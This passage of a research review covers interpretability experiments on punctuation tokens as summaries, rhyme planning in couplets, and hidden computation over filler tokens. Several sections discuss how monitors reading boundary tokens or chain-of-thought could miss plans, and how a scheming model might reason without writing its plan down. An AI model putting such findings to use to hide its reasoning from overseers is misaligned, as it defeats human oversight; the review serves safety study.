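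Dilution complicates both tests. A position can appear sufficient because the test has removed signals that would normally compete with it, and it can appear necessary even when the information is available elsewhere. In layer 4, for example, zeroing the full stops ruined the answers even though the question mark's hidden state was sufficient by itself.

Chauhan and colleagues also swapped hidden states between prompts, which avoids feeding the model abnormal zeros. For example, they replaced the hidden state at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple" and asked, "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, the answer matched the inserted sentence about 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 but was small at every layer in Gemma.

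Swapping the words of the first sentence, but not its full stop, had a much stronger effect in early layers than in later ones. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this effect dropped at about the layer where the effect of swapping the full stop peaked. This suggests that information moves from the sentence to its full stop around layer 4.

The differences between the models are hard to explain. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that they might come from Gemma's longer context window compared with GPT-2's, or from its training on another model's outputs. But the models also differ in size, from 124 million to 2 billion parameters, and in how they were fine-tuned. The researchers updated all of GPT-2's weights but trained only a small set of added weights for the other two. All three models were also trained on one kind of puzzle, so they may have learned to use punctuation in a way that models without this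 training don't.

### Summaries and attention sinks

A token can attract a lot of attention without supplying useful content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines an attention sink by this mismatch. The first token is the usual example, but strong delimiters can also become sinks. Because attention weights sum to one, a head must assign all of its weight even when no token is relevant.

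Models can depend on sinks even though sinks carry little content. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how researchers discovered this when they tried to save memory by discarding old entries from the KV cache. Predictions became much worse once the first few tokens were gone, and keeping four of them solved the problem.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how full stops and line breaks can become sinks much as the first token does. In early layers, several heads process them almost as if no tokens came before them. A few numbers in their hidden states then become extremely large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes earlier work reporting that these numbers are nearly the same in every context, so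 they can't summarize a particular sentence.

The same kind of token can therefore be a sink in one case and a summary in another. The table lists the results to expect from common tests in each case.

| Test at a punctuation mark | If it is only a sink | If it holds a summary the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| measure attention to it | high | can be high |
| set its hidden state to zero | may disrupt the model | may disrupt the model |
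| replace its state with an average | little effect | the model loses information |
| insert its state from another text | little effect | the answer shifts towards the other text |

Zeroing can't distinguish a sink from a summary, which is another reason to be cautious about the results from GPT-2. The swaps at layer 4 are better evidence of a summary. In Pythia-2.8b, Tigges and colleagues replaced each comma's hidden state in the film reviews with the average over all commas, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. If the commas had served only as sinks, this replacement should have caused little loss, so the drop supports the view that they held information about the individual review.

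Results from compressed caches are harder to interpret. *SepLLM* (2024) argues that separators, such as commas and full stops, condense the text before them. Its method saves memory by keeping only the first tokens, the separators and the most recent tokens in the cache. Models trained from scratch under this restriction plausibly do store summaries in separators, because they have no other way to reach older text. A model trained normally might instead need some of the separators as attention sinks.

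Researchers also disagree about what sinks do. Some regard them as places for unused attention, others as places where the model stores information for later. *Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that sinks play an active role. In Llama-8B, the first token's value vectors point away from those of meaningful words. Based on the effects of zeroing these vectors, the paper concludes that they suppress noise from weakly relevant tokens. Even if sinks affect the output in this way, they need not contain a summary of the text.

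### How far the summary role generalizes

McCoy and colleagues ran the most direct test in a larger model, using GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Here they measured the language model's own answers on tasks such as arithmetic, predicting the output of computer code and rewriting sentences. They edited hidden states at all layers and all affected tokens, including the full stop where there was one. One edit changed "spy" to "astronaut" in a sentence that the model had to rewrite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model answered as if it had read the altered input 90% of the time.

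They then edited only the hidden states at the changed word, so later tokens still held information about the original word. Replacing one word with another worked almost as well as before, but moving a word to a different role, such as from describing the object to describing the subject, worked much less well.

GPT-OSS therefore seems to get the identity of a word mainly from the word's own position, while information about sentence structure is spread over several tokens. A copy of the word at the full stop may be readable but contribute little to the answer. The tasks may partly explain this result, since copying individual words favors attending to those words directly. Judging the tone or intent of a long passage could depend more on summaries.

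The evidence that punctuation contains information about earlier text is much broader than the evidence that models use it there. Researchers could reconstruct short sentences from full stops in all seven models they tried, but the clearest evidence that models use this information comes from experiments on sentiment in Pythia-2.8b and on fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and DeepSeek. The small Gemma model showed almost no response to the same swaps. Researchers have tested line breaks less directly as summaries, although they have studied them as places where models might plan the next line. Full stops are thus reasonable positions for a monitor to read, but these experiments did not test whether they preserve signs of harmful intent in long texts.

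## Probing and patching studies of plans

Unlike a summary at a full stop, a plan concerns text that the model has not yet written. If models stored plans at predictable positions, a monitor could read them before the model acted on them. Most researchers who have looked for such positions have used rhyming poetry.

### Rhyming couplets as a test

Researchers give a model the first line of a couplet and let it write the second, which has to rhyme with the first. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write such a line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads up to it. The line break is a natural place for this choice because it can attend to the whole first line and comes directly before the second.

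The rhyming task is easy to control because the target is a single word, a pronouncing dictionary can check the rhyme, and changing the last word of the first line changes which rhymes are correct. But the first line already determines the sound of the rhyme, so a hidden state that contains "-ight" at the line break may only reflect the last word of that line. Stronger evidence of a plan would be a hidden state that makes a particular word more likely, such as "night" over "light", or earlier words in the second line that lead up to its ending.

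### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both kinds of evidence in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's multilayer perceptrons, with 30 million features. These features are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable word or idea. The researchers traced back from the word "rabbit" and found that features at the line break represented the sound of "it" and activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

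They then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", taken from another poem. They tried this at each token position, but it changed the final word only at the line break. In 25 other poems, they added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line changed too, and one second line went from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

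Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features. Lindsey and colleagues also don't report in how many poems the line break was the only effective position. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that the study didn't analyse activations at the last word of the first line. The rhyme sound could therefore also reach the second line directly from that word, even if features for specific words matter only at the line break.

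### Decodable at the line break but rarely used

Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They took 1,200 couplets written by another model, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyming word from hidden states at various positions, and tested the probes on the other 200.

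On average, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words. In couplets, probes at the line break did much better, and also did better than probes at the words of the second line. The advantage of the line break over the first word of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero only in larger models.

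These probes could succeed without any plan, because attention may copy information about the previous word's sound to the line break even if nothing later uses it. Ma and Rui therefore patched hidden states between prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They used five pairs and generated 20 completions per pair in each condition. The prompts already contained the first three words of the second line, so the patch could affect only the rest. The table shows how often completions switched to the other prompt's rhyme when the researchers replaced the hidden states at one position in every layer.

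| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which replacing the hidden state at the line break had a substantial effect. To find where in the network the rhyme information moved to that position, Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state one layer at a time. In the early layers, replacing the state at the last word changed the rhyme, but this effect fell sharply around layer 30 of 62. Around the same layer, replacing the state at the line break began to change the rhyme, and at layer 33 it redirected 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. Replacing the state at the comma between the two positions had almost no effect, although the comma can also attend to the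 whole line.

Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry information from the last word of the first line to the line break. At the line break, some of these heads gave more than 95% of their attention to that word. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect, but replacing all five at the line break redirected 46% of completions. To isolate the route from the last word through these heads, Ma and Rui changed the hidden state at that word, saved the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This redirected 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at layer 33. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

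With only five prompt pairs, these percentages are imprecise. The rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and its 63% average is probably somewhat inflated because it was the highest of any layer. The evidence for the handoff itself is stronger. Replacing every layer at once, which avoids choosing a layer, gave a similar rate. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40, tested with ten rhyme sounds and a larger set of prompts, redirected 85% to 95% of completions. Ma and Rui could not explain why only this model showed a handoff. Size alone can't be the reason, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't show one.

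### Two copies of the rhyme

Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered at a single token, using the difference in mean activations between lines with two different rhyme sounds. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, including the versions without chat training. These results agree with Ma and Rui's on the models both studies tested, which don't include Gemma 2.

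The two studies differ on how much Gemma 3 27B depends on the line break. Ma and Rui say that after the handoff, the model reads the rhyme mainly from the line break. Maar and colleagues found that the model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, but failed to rhyme when they blocked both. The line break is therefore not necessary for rhyming, though changing it is often enough to redirect the rhyme.

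These results are compatible if later tokens combine two copies of the rhyme. Suppose the original rhyme is "-ight" and the inserted one is "-ear". The copy at the last word adds 1 point of support for its rhyme, the copy at the line break adds 2, and the model produces the rhyme with more support.

| Intervention | Support for "-ight" | Support for "-ear" | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | -ight |
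| block attention to the line break | 1 | 0 | -ight |
| insert "-ear" at the line break | 1 | 2 | -ear |
| insert "-ear" at the last word, before the handoff | 0 | 3 | -ear |
| insert "-ear" at the last word, after the handoff | 2 | 1 | -ight |

These invented numbers reproduce the main results for Gemma 3 27B. Inserting a conflicting rhyme outweighs the remaining copy, but when a copy is only removed, nothing counteracts the other. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read from both positions during the second line. In four examples, copying these heads' outputs from a steered run into a normal run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect on the next word.

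A sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not at the one after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. So the line break doesn't hold the rhyme merely because it collects whatever came before it. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to either line break, which fits the failure of steering there.

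However, the line break seems to hold mostly a rhyme sound rather than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to make the models choose between "night" and "light", steering at the line break changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. But Lindsey and colleagues could often make Claude 3.5 Haiku use a specific word, even one that didn't rhyme. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may appear only in larger models.

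### Whether the second line prepares for its ending

Lindsey and colleagues' strongest evidence was that the whole line changed along with the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make this part of their definition of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model plans only if it has an internal representation that causes it to write a particular word or idea later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). A model may meet only the first condition. For example, it may represent "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", and this may later cause it to write "Austin". But the next word, "is", would be the same for any capital, so the representation doesn't have to influence it.

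The first experiment tested planning over a very short distance in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the word after it is likely to be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Its hidden state at "is" contained features for "accountant". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many errors in smaller models. Amplifying random features did not help.

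Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning in couplets. They suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while without intervention they produced the original rhyme about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second line written under steering and had the steered model complete it. The model produced the new rhyme no more often than when it completed the original second line. The models seemed to make little use of the rhyme when starting the line and to retrieve the sound only near the end, when features that track the approaching line ending directed attention back to the first line.

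Maar and colleagues define planning in almost the same way but report backward planning in all 23 of their models, which include Qwen3. Their test removes the whole first line and the last word of the second, then lets the model complete what remains. In every model, the word the model supplied rhymed with the removed first line more often than chance. Second lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. The topic of the first line can't easily explain this result, because steering changed the intended rhyme but not the first line.

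The definitions therefore don't explain the disagreement about Qwen3, but differences between the tests may. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line and the steering could both supply a rhyme whatever the second line said, which could hide a weak effect of the second line's wording. In Maar and colleagues' test, the second line is the only source of information, so even slight preparation can produce a better-than-chance result. Both results are consistent with models that adjust a few words near the end of the line but seldom build the whole line around its ending. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this in the 14-billion-parameter model, where a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the phrase "in the night".

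Different meanings of "planning" explain more of the conflict with *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026). Jacopin uses "prolepsis" for a decision that a model makes in its early layers and that no later layer corrects. The term refers to how early in its pass through the layers the model decides, not how many words ahead. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the prompt stopped just before the last word of a four-line poem. Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" rhymes and added a feature for "around" at each of 31 positions. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the final prompt token, where it rose to 0.457.

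The first version of the paper called this position the planning site and presented the result as a replication of Lindsey and colleagues. According to a July 2026 correction, the effective position was the final prompt token, and the same intervention at the line break had no effect in either model (Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B). Since the rhyme was the next word, the experiment shows where a feature can change the next prediction. It doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which requires a planned word further ahead.

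| Study | Models | Position where an intervention changed the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | line break |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | last word in most; also the line break in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | last word in all; also the line break in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14B | end of the first line, in the larger models |
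| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | final prompt token |

Jacopin also reports that six simpler methods, including steering with average differences and activation patching, failed to redirect the rhyme. Jacopin applied these two methods at the final prompt token, while Maar and colleagues steered successfully at the end of the preceding line. This suggests that Jacopin's choice of position partly explains the failure. Jacopin's corrected paper no longer claims that transcoders are necessary in general.

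Maar and colleagues also found planning outside poetry. They asked models questions whose answers were nouns such as "whale" and "elephant", and steered the models towards the other noun near the end of the question. This changed how often all 23 models wrote "a" or "an" before the answer. Steering was usually most effective at the last word of the question, rather than at the punctuation or line break after it.

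A model could choose the right article without representing the answer, so the researchers tried to separate the two with arithmetic. In one prompt, 4 of 7 keys were lost and the question was how many were left. Steering at the question mark made Gemma 3 27B begin with "there is" in 93% of samples and answer "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so steering must have changed the number as well as the verb in this case. But across the ten questions of this kind, the answer changed from 3 to 1 in only 9% of samples.

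### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked further ahead than a line of verse. They trained small neural-network probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict six properties of the response before the model wrote any of it:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that appears in a story
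- the option chosen in a multiple-choice question after an explanation
- whether an answer is correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim is correct

The probes predicted all six response attributes better than random guessing, both in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and in the versions without chat training. They also worked, less accurately, on prompts from a different dataset. They predicted response length much more accurately than the models' own estimates did. Dong and colleagues concluded that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt.

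The results may instead show that the prompt makes the response predictable. A question about why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a request for the capital of France, and a story set at a pond is more likely to include a duck than a camel. Dong and colleagues generated each response by always taking the most probable next word, so the prompt determined the response. Any information about the prompt could then help a probe predict the response, even if the model's activations did not yet contain a plan. Beating random guessing doesn't rule this out. A better comparison would be a classifier given only the prompt's text, because a probe that beat it would have found something about the model's own processing.

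Dong and colleagues also applied their probes during the response. Accuracy in predicting the animal and the correctness of an answer was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an initial outline, followed by local word choice and then renewed planning. But the probes were trained at the end of the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model stored the information in a different form in the middle of the response.

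Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models use the information that such a probe detects. They repeated the animal task, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and adds a sentence introducing a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, their probes' F1 scores, which account for both false positives and false negatives, were 0.6 to 0.7 in all layers but the first. They then replaced the final prompt token's hidden states at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, fewer than 10% of the new stories contained the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original one.

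The animal that could be read at the final prompt token therefore had little influence on the story. The model could still have had a plan, because the original first sentence remained in the KV cache and earlier tokens could have held the choice. The words before the animal were usually generic, which is another reason Hanna and Ameisen think a plan is unlikely. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many animals. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they found influences the response.

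A monitor doesn't always need to distinguish a plan from a prediction. If a probe predicts from the prompt that the answer will probably be wrong, an operator can act on the warning whether or not the model has already planned its answer. The distinction matters when an ordinary prompt gives no sign of what the model will do. If a model had a hidden aim that led it to answer an innocent question dishonestly, a probe that relied on the question's topic would miss the dishonesty.

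### From rhymes to plans that matter for safety

None of these experiments involved a deceptive plan or one with several steps. Couplets suit the available methods because researchers know what the plan should contain, roughly where it should form and when the model will carry it out. A plan to mislead a user may have no single target word and may affect many sentences over a long conversation. Activation patching also requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the plan, and researchers would struggle to build these for such a plan.

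Hanna and Ameisen discuss scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Reading a model's chain of thought would not be enough to catch scheming if the model could plan well without writing its plan down. They found little complex planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the ability grew with size. They also suggest that it might be stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning. In ordinary training, a model always continues from correct text, even if it would have written the wrong word. A model trained on its own output must continue from its own earlier words, including mistakes, so it may gain more from planning ahead. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, so the results can't show how far today's strongest models plan.

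In the couplet studies, most open models planned the rhyme using the last word of the first line rather than the line break, which the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had suggested as the likely place. If the same is true of other plans, a monitor that reads only boundary tokens could depend on a copy that the model doesn't use, or miss a plan that is never copied there. Removing one copy of a plan may also not be enough to block it, since removing one copy of the rhyme from Gemma 3 27B left another that the model could use.

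Hanna and Ameisen propose a way to study plans that have no single target word. Researchers could choose a direction in the hidden states that represents a broader action, such as refusing or making a certain suggestion, and trace which earlier features cause it. In principle, this could show at which tokens a hidden goal begins to influence an answer. The method would require transcoders for larger models, but few exist. It would also require a direction known to represent the action itself, which is hard to establish, since researchers studying refusal still disagree about whether some directions represent harm or the model's response to it.

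## Experiments on computation over filler tokens

In the planning experiments, the prompt's wording often made the model's output predictable, so a successful probe was hard to interpret. Filler tokens avoid part of this problem. If the same row of dots follows every question, any question-specific information in the dots' hidden states must have arrived through attention, as with the template tokens. Experiments with filler also test whether people can follow a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, as much AI oversight assumes.

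### Early tests

Written reasoning improves a model's answers, but it also gives the model more token positions to work with. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separated the two effects by replacing the reasoning with dots. Accuracy was no higher than when the model answered immediately, which suggests that the extra positions alone did not help.

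Tests at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave the same result for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. GPT-4 was a partial exception, as its accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points on school maths word problems but showed no clear gain on three other kinds of problem.

These results could mean that transformers can't use filler, or only that these models had not learned to. Pfau and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on the 3SUM puzzle, which asks whether any three entries in a list add up to zero. On lists of 6 entries, the model solved the puzzle with or without filler dots. On lists of 12, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing. The version without dots had trained for five times as many passes through the data.

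Pfau and colleagues tested whether the dots' hidden states contributed to the answer by freezing most of a trained model and retraining only its last attention layer, with access to fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when 60% of them were available. On an easier puzzle that a model could solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough.

The model needed a lot of help to learn to use dots. Half of its training examples wrote out the sum of every pair of entries, which showed it a method it could carry out in parallel using the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, the same as without filler. Training on written solutions in which each step depended on the previous one, as in most human reasoning, didn't help either. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although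 the transformer design allowed it.

### Gains without special training

By the end of 2025, some large models benefited from filler tokens, although nobody had deliberately trained them to. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems and on generated arithmetic expressions. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each competition problem, and 1 to 100 followed each arithmetic expression.

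| Model | Competition problems, without → with filler | Arithmetic, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% → 51.0% | 46.8% → 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% → 44.0% | 44.0% → 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% → 46.1% | 43.2% → 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% → 53.3% | 53.2% → 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% → 29.1% | 25.0% → 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% → 18.4% | 15.0% → 14.2% |

The gain for Opus 4.5 is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0000004). On the competition problems, dots and placeholder Latin text worked about as well as counting, as did repeating the problem five times, which raised accuracy to 51.2%. Repetition also raised Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score to 68.3%, so that model can use extra tokens even though counting disrupted it.

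A reader suggested that the filler might signal that the question deserved a careful answer. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that filler would follow and then leaving it out. Accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as without any mention of filler. When the filler was included but the prompt called it a distraction, accuracy was 51.1%, so the tokens themselves made the difference.

Greenblatt's results are consistent with filler helping only with the arithmetic in maths problems. Many of these problems involve a lot of arithmetic, parts of which a model can do in parallel. This could explain why filler helps at all, even though a solution usually consists of steps that depend on one another and extra positions add no depth.

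### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) extended the comparison to 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi, animal names and random tokens. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating arithmetic expressions and counting the variables in a piece of code. The paper reports gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table shows some of the results for counting from 1 to 100, the only filler tested on all 13 models.

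| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but this figure is unreliable. The model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to, and Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers, so the remaining problems were probably easier than average. Results for Opus 4.5 show how large this distortion can be. When the model produced the filler itself and was free to write more, it got 67% of the remaining answers right. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, which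 prevented written reasoning, its accuracy was 57% to 58%.

The effect also depends on the type of filler. In Qwen3-235B, digits of pi and random numbers lowered multiplication accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples, but raised it when the prompt contained ten. Almost every kind of filler helped Opus 4.5. In Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to nearly zero, and the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers. Filler can therefore change how a model behaves, as well as how much it can compute before answering.

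### Patching and probing the filler span

On the variable-counting task, animal names helped Qwen3-235B much more than Fibonacci numbers did. Baherwani and colleagues ran the model with Fibonacci numbers and, at different layers, replaced the hidden states over the whole filler span with those from a run with animal names. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two fillers each patch closed.

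| Layer patched | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |

The high figure at layer 0 is expected, since a hidden state there contains little besides the token itself, so patching it is nearly the same as swapping the words. A patch at layer 30 still had its full effect, while one at layer 70 came too late. The rest of the model therefore seems to get the useful information from the filler mostly between these layers.

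Patching a single position closed almost none of the gap. Filler made of fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers worked nearly as well as animal names alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. The benefit therefore depends on many positions, especially the early ones.

However, the two runs used different filler words, so the result shows that the hidden states over animal names are more useful to the model but doesn't show that they contain partial results for the question. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that these states might influence later computation without holding any of it.

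They also trained a probe to predict the correct answer from hidden states averaged over the filler span, where chance accuracy was 20%. At layer 75, the probe reached 70% with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56% in a run without filler. A probe on any single filler position found no meaningful signal, so a monitor that sampled one position would have missed information that was readable from the whole span.

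### Gains when the filler cannot read the question

The usual explanation for these gains is that each extra position gives the model another place to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-235B by blocking attention from the filler tokens to everything before them. If the explanation were correct, the gain should have disappeared, because the filler positions could no longer hold any information about the question.

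Filler tokens still improved accuracy when they couldn't attend to the question. On multiplication without worked examples, accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with counting tokens as filler, and 60.7% with counting tokens that couldn't attend to the question. In another set of runs, the figures were 41.8%, 47.2% and 48.8%. These gains therefore can't come from the model working on the question at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or help by moving the answer further from the question.

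This weakens the case for extra computation but doesn't refute it in general, because the masking results come from one model on one task, and the gains were only a few points. In Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question raised accuracy on multiplication by 8.9 points, but placing the same filler before the question raised it by only 1.6. Filler before the question can't attend to it, so this result fits Opus 4.5 using the filler positions to process the question. But the difference could also come from the distance between the question and the answer, which only filler after the question increases. An increase in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model computes anything at the filler positions.

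### Attempts to train the benefit into a model

If filler can help a model reason without leaving a readable trace, a concern is that training could strengthen this ability. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen it in Qwen3-235B and failed. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and let the model choose its own filler for multiplication problems. Within about 30 training steps, it settled on NATO spelling alphabet words and the names of colours and fruits.

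Training improved the model's multiplication, but the improvement didn't depend on filler. In a test with 10,000 problems, a model trained this way scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler, a difference well within chance. Baherwani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-235B to imitate filler sequences written by Opus 4.5. It learned to reproduce the sequences but gained no advantage from them. This would be expected if the benefit for Opus 4.5 comes from its hidden states, because the sequences don't record those states.

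The failure is consistent with the difficulty Pfau and colleagues had with small models, but it does not explain how Opus 4.5 and other models acquired the ability. The experiments covered only one model and a few training methods.

### Intermediate values at filler positions

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what filler positions hold. It studies two large open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion), on four tasks with known intermediate values. In the first, the model adds a number to a numerical fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. In the second, it adds the atomic numbers of two elements. In the third, it has to give a letter, such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. In the fourth, it solves a short system of equations, calculating each value from numbers in the prompt.

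| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Letter of a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the first task, while scrambled sequences helped less. As with Opus 4.5, filler before the question didn't help. Qwen3-480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition, so not every model of this size benefits.

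Brauer and colleagues first looked at attention in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, as much as 15.8% of the answer position's attention at layer 40 went to the question. With filler, this share dropped to 3% or 4%, while a row of 10 dots received 13% and a row of 100 received 18%. The dots attended to the question and to earlier dots. Information could thus pass from the question through the dots to the answer, much as the template tokens seem to relay signs of harm.

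They then applied the logit lens to the hidden states to see which numbers ranked highest. In the paper's main example, the model has to add 77 and 35, the atomic numbers of iridium and bromine. It answers wrongly without filler but gives the correct sum, 112, with filler. The table uses these values to show where DeepSeek V3 most clearly encodes each part of such a sum. The last column shows how often the lens ranked the right number first at each place, in correctly answered questions with ten dots.

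| Value | Example | Position | Layer | Right number ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first number | 77 | the label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| second number | 35 | a dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| sum | 112 | answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The two numbers are clearest at different positions but at almost the same layer, and the sum follows eight layers later. This is what we would expect if filler tokens give the model more positions to compute in but no more layers. The model can look up both numbers in parallel, but it still has to add them afterward.

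When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were usually still readable, but their sum rarely was. The sum ranked in the top two numbers in 21.7% of correct cases and 2% of wrong ones. The model had retrieved the atomic numbers but failed to add them, which can't be determined from the dots or the wrong answer.

The equations show that the filler holds more than copies of the prompt. In one question, a variable starts at 50, and the model has to double it to 100, subtract 21 to get 79, double that to 158 and subtract 29 to reach 129. Across such questions in DeepSeek V3, the calculated middle value (79 here) ranked among the top two numbers over the filler in 82% of cases, while the starting value (50) did so in only 2%. The intermediate values appeared in roughly the same order of layers as when the model answered without filler, but were spread over more positions. When the model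 wrote out its reasoning instead, each value became readable just before the model wrote it.

### Transplanting the filler's keys and values

The logit lens shows only that an observer can read these values. To test whether the model uses them, Brauer and colleagues replaced the KV cache entries at one question's filler positions with those from another question, leaving all other positions unchanged. Suppose the original question adds 62 to the atomic number of silicon (14), giving 76, and the other adds 62 to that of carbon (6), giving 68. If the model relies on the information at the filler positions, inserting the entries from the carbon question should make 68 more likely.

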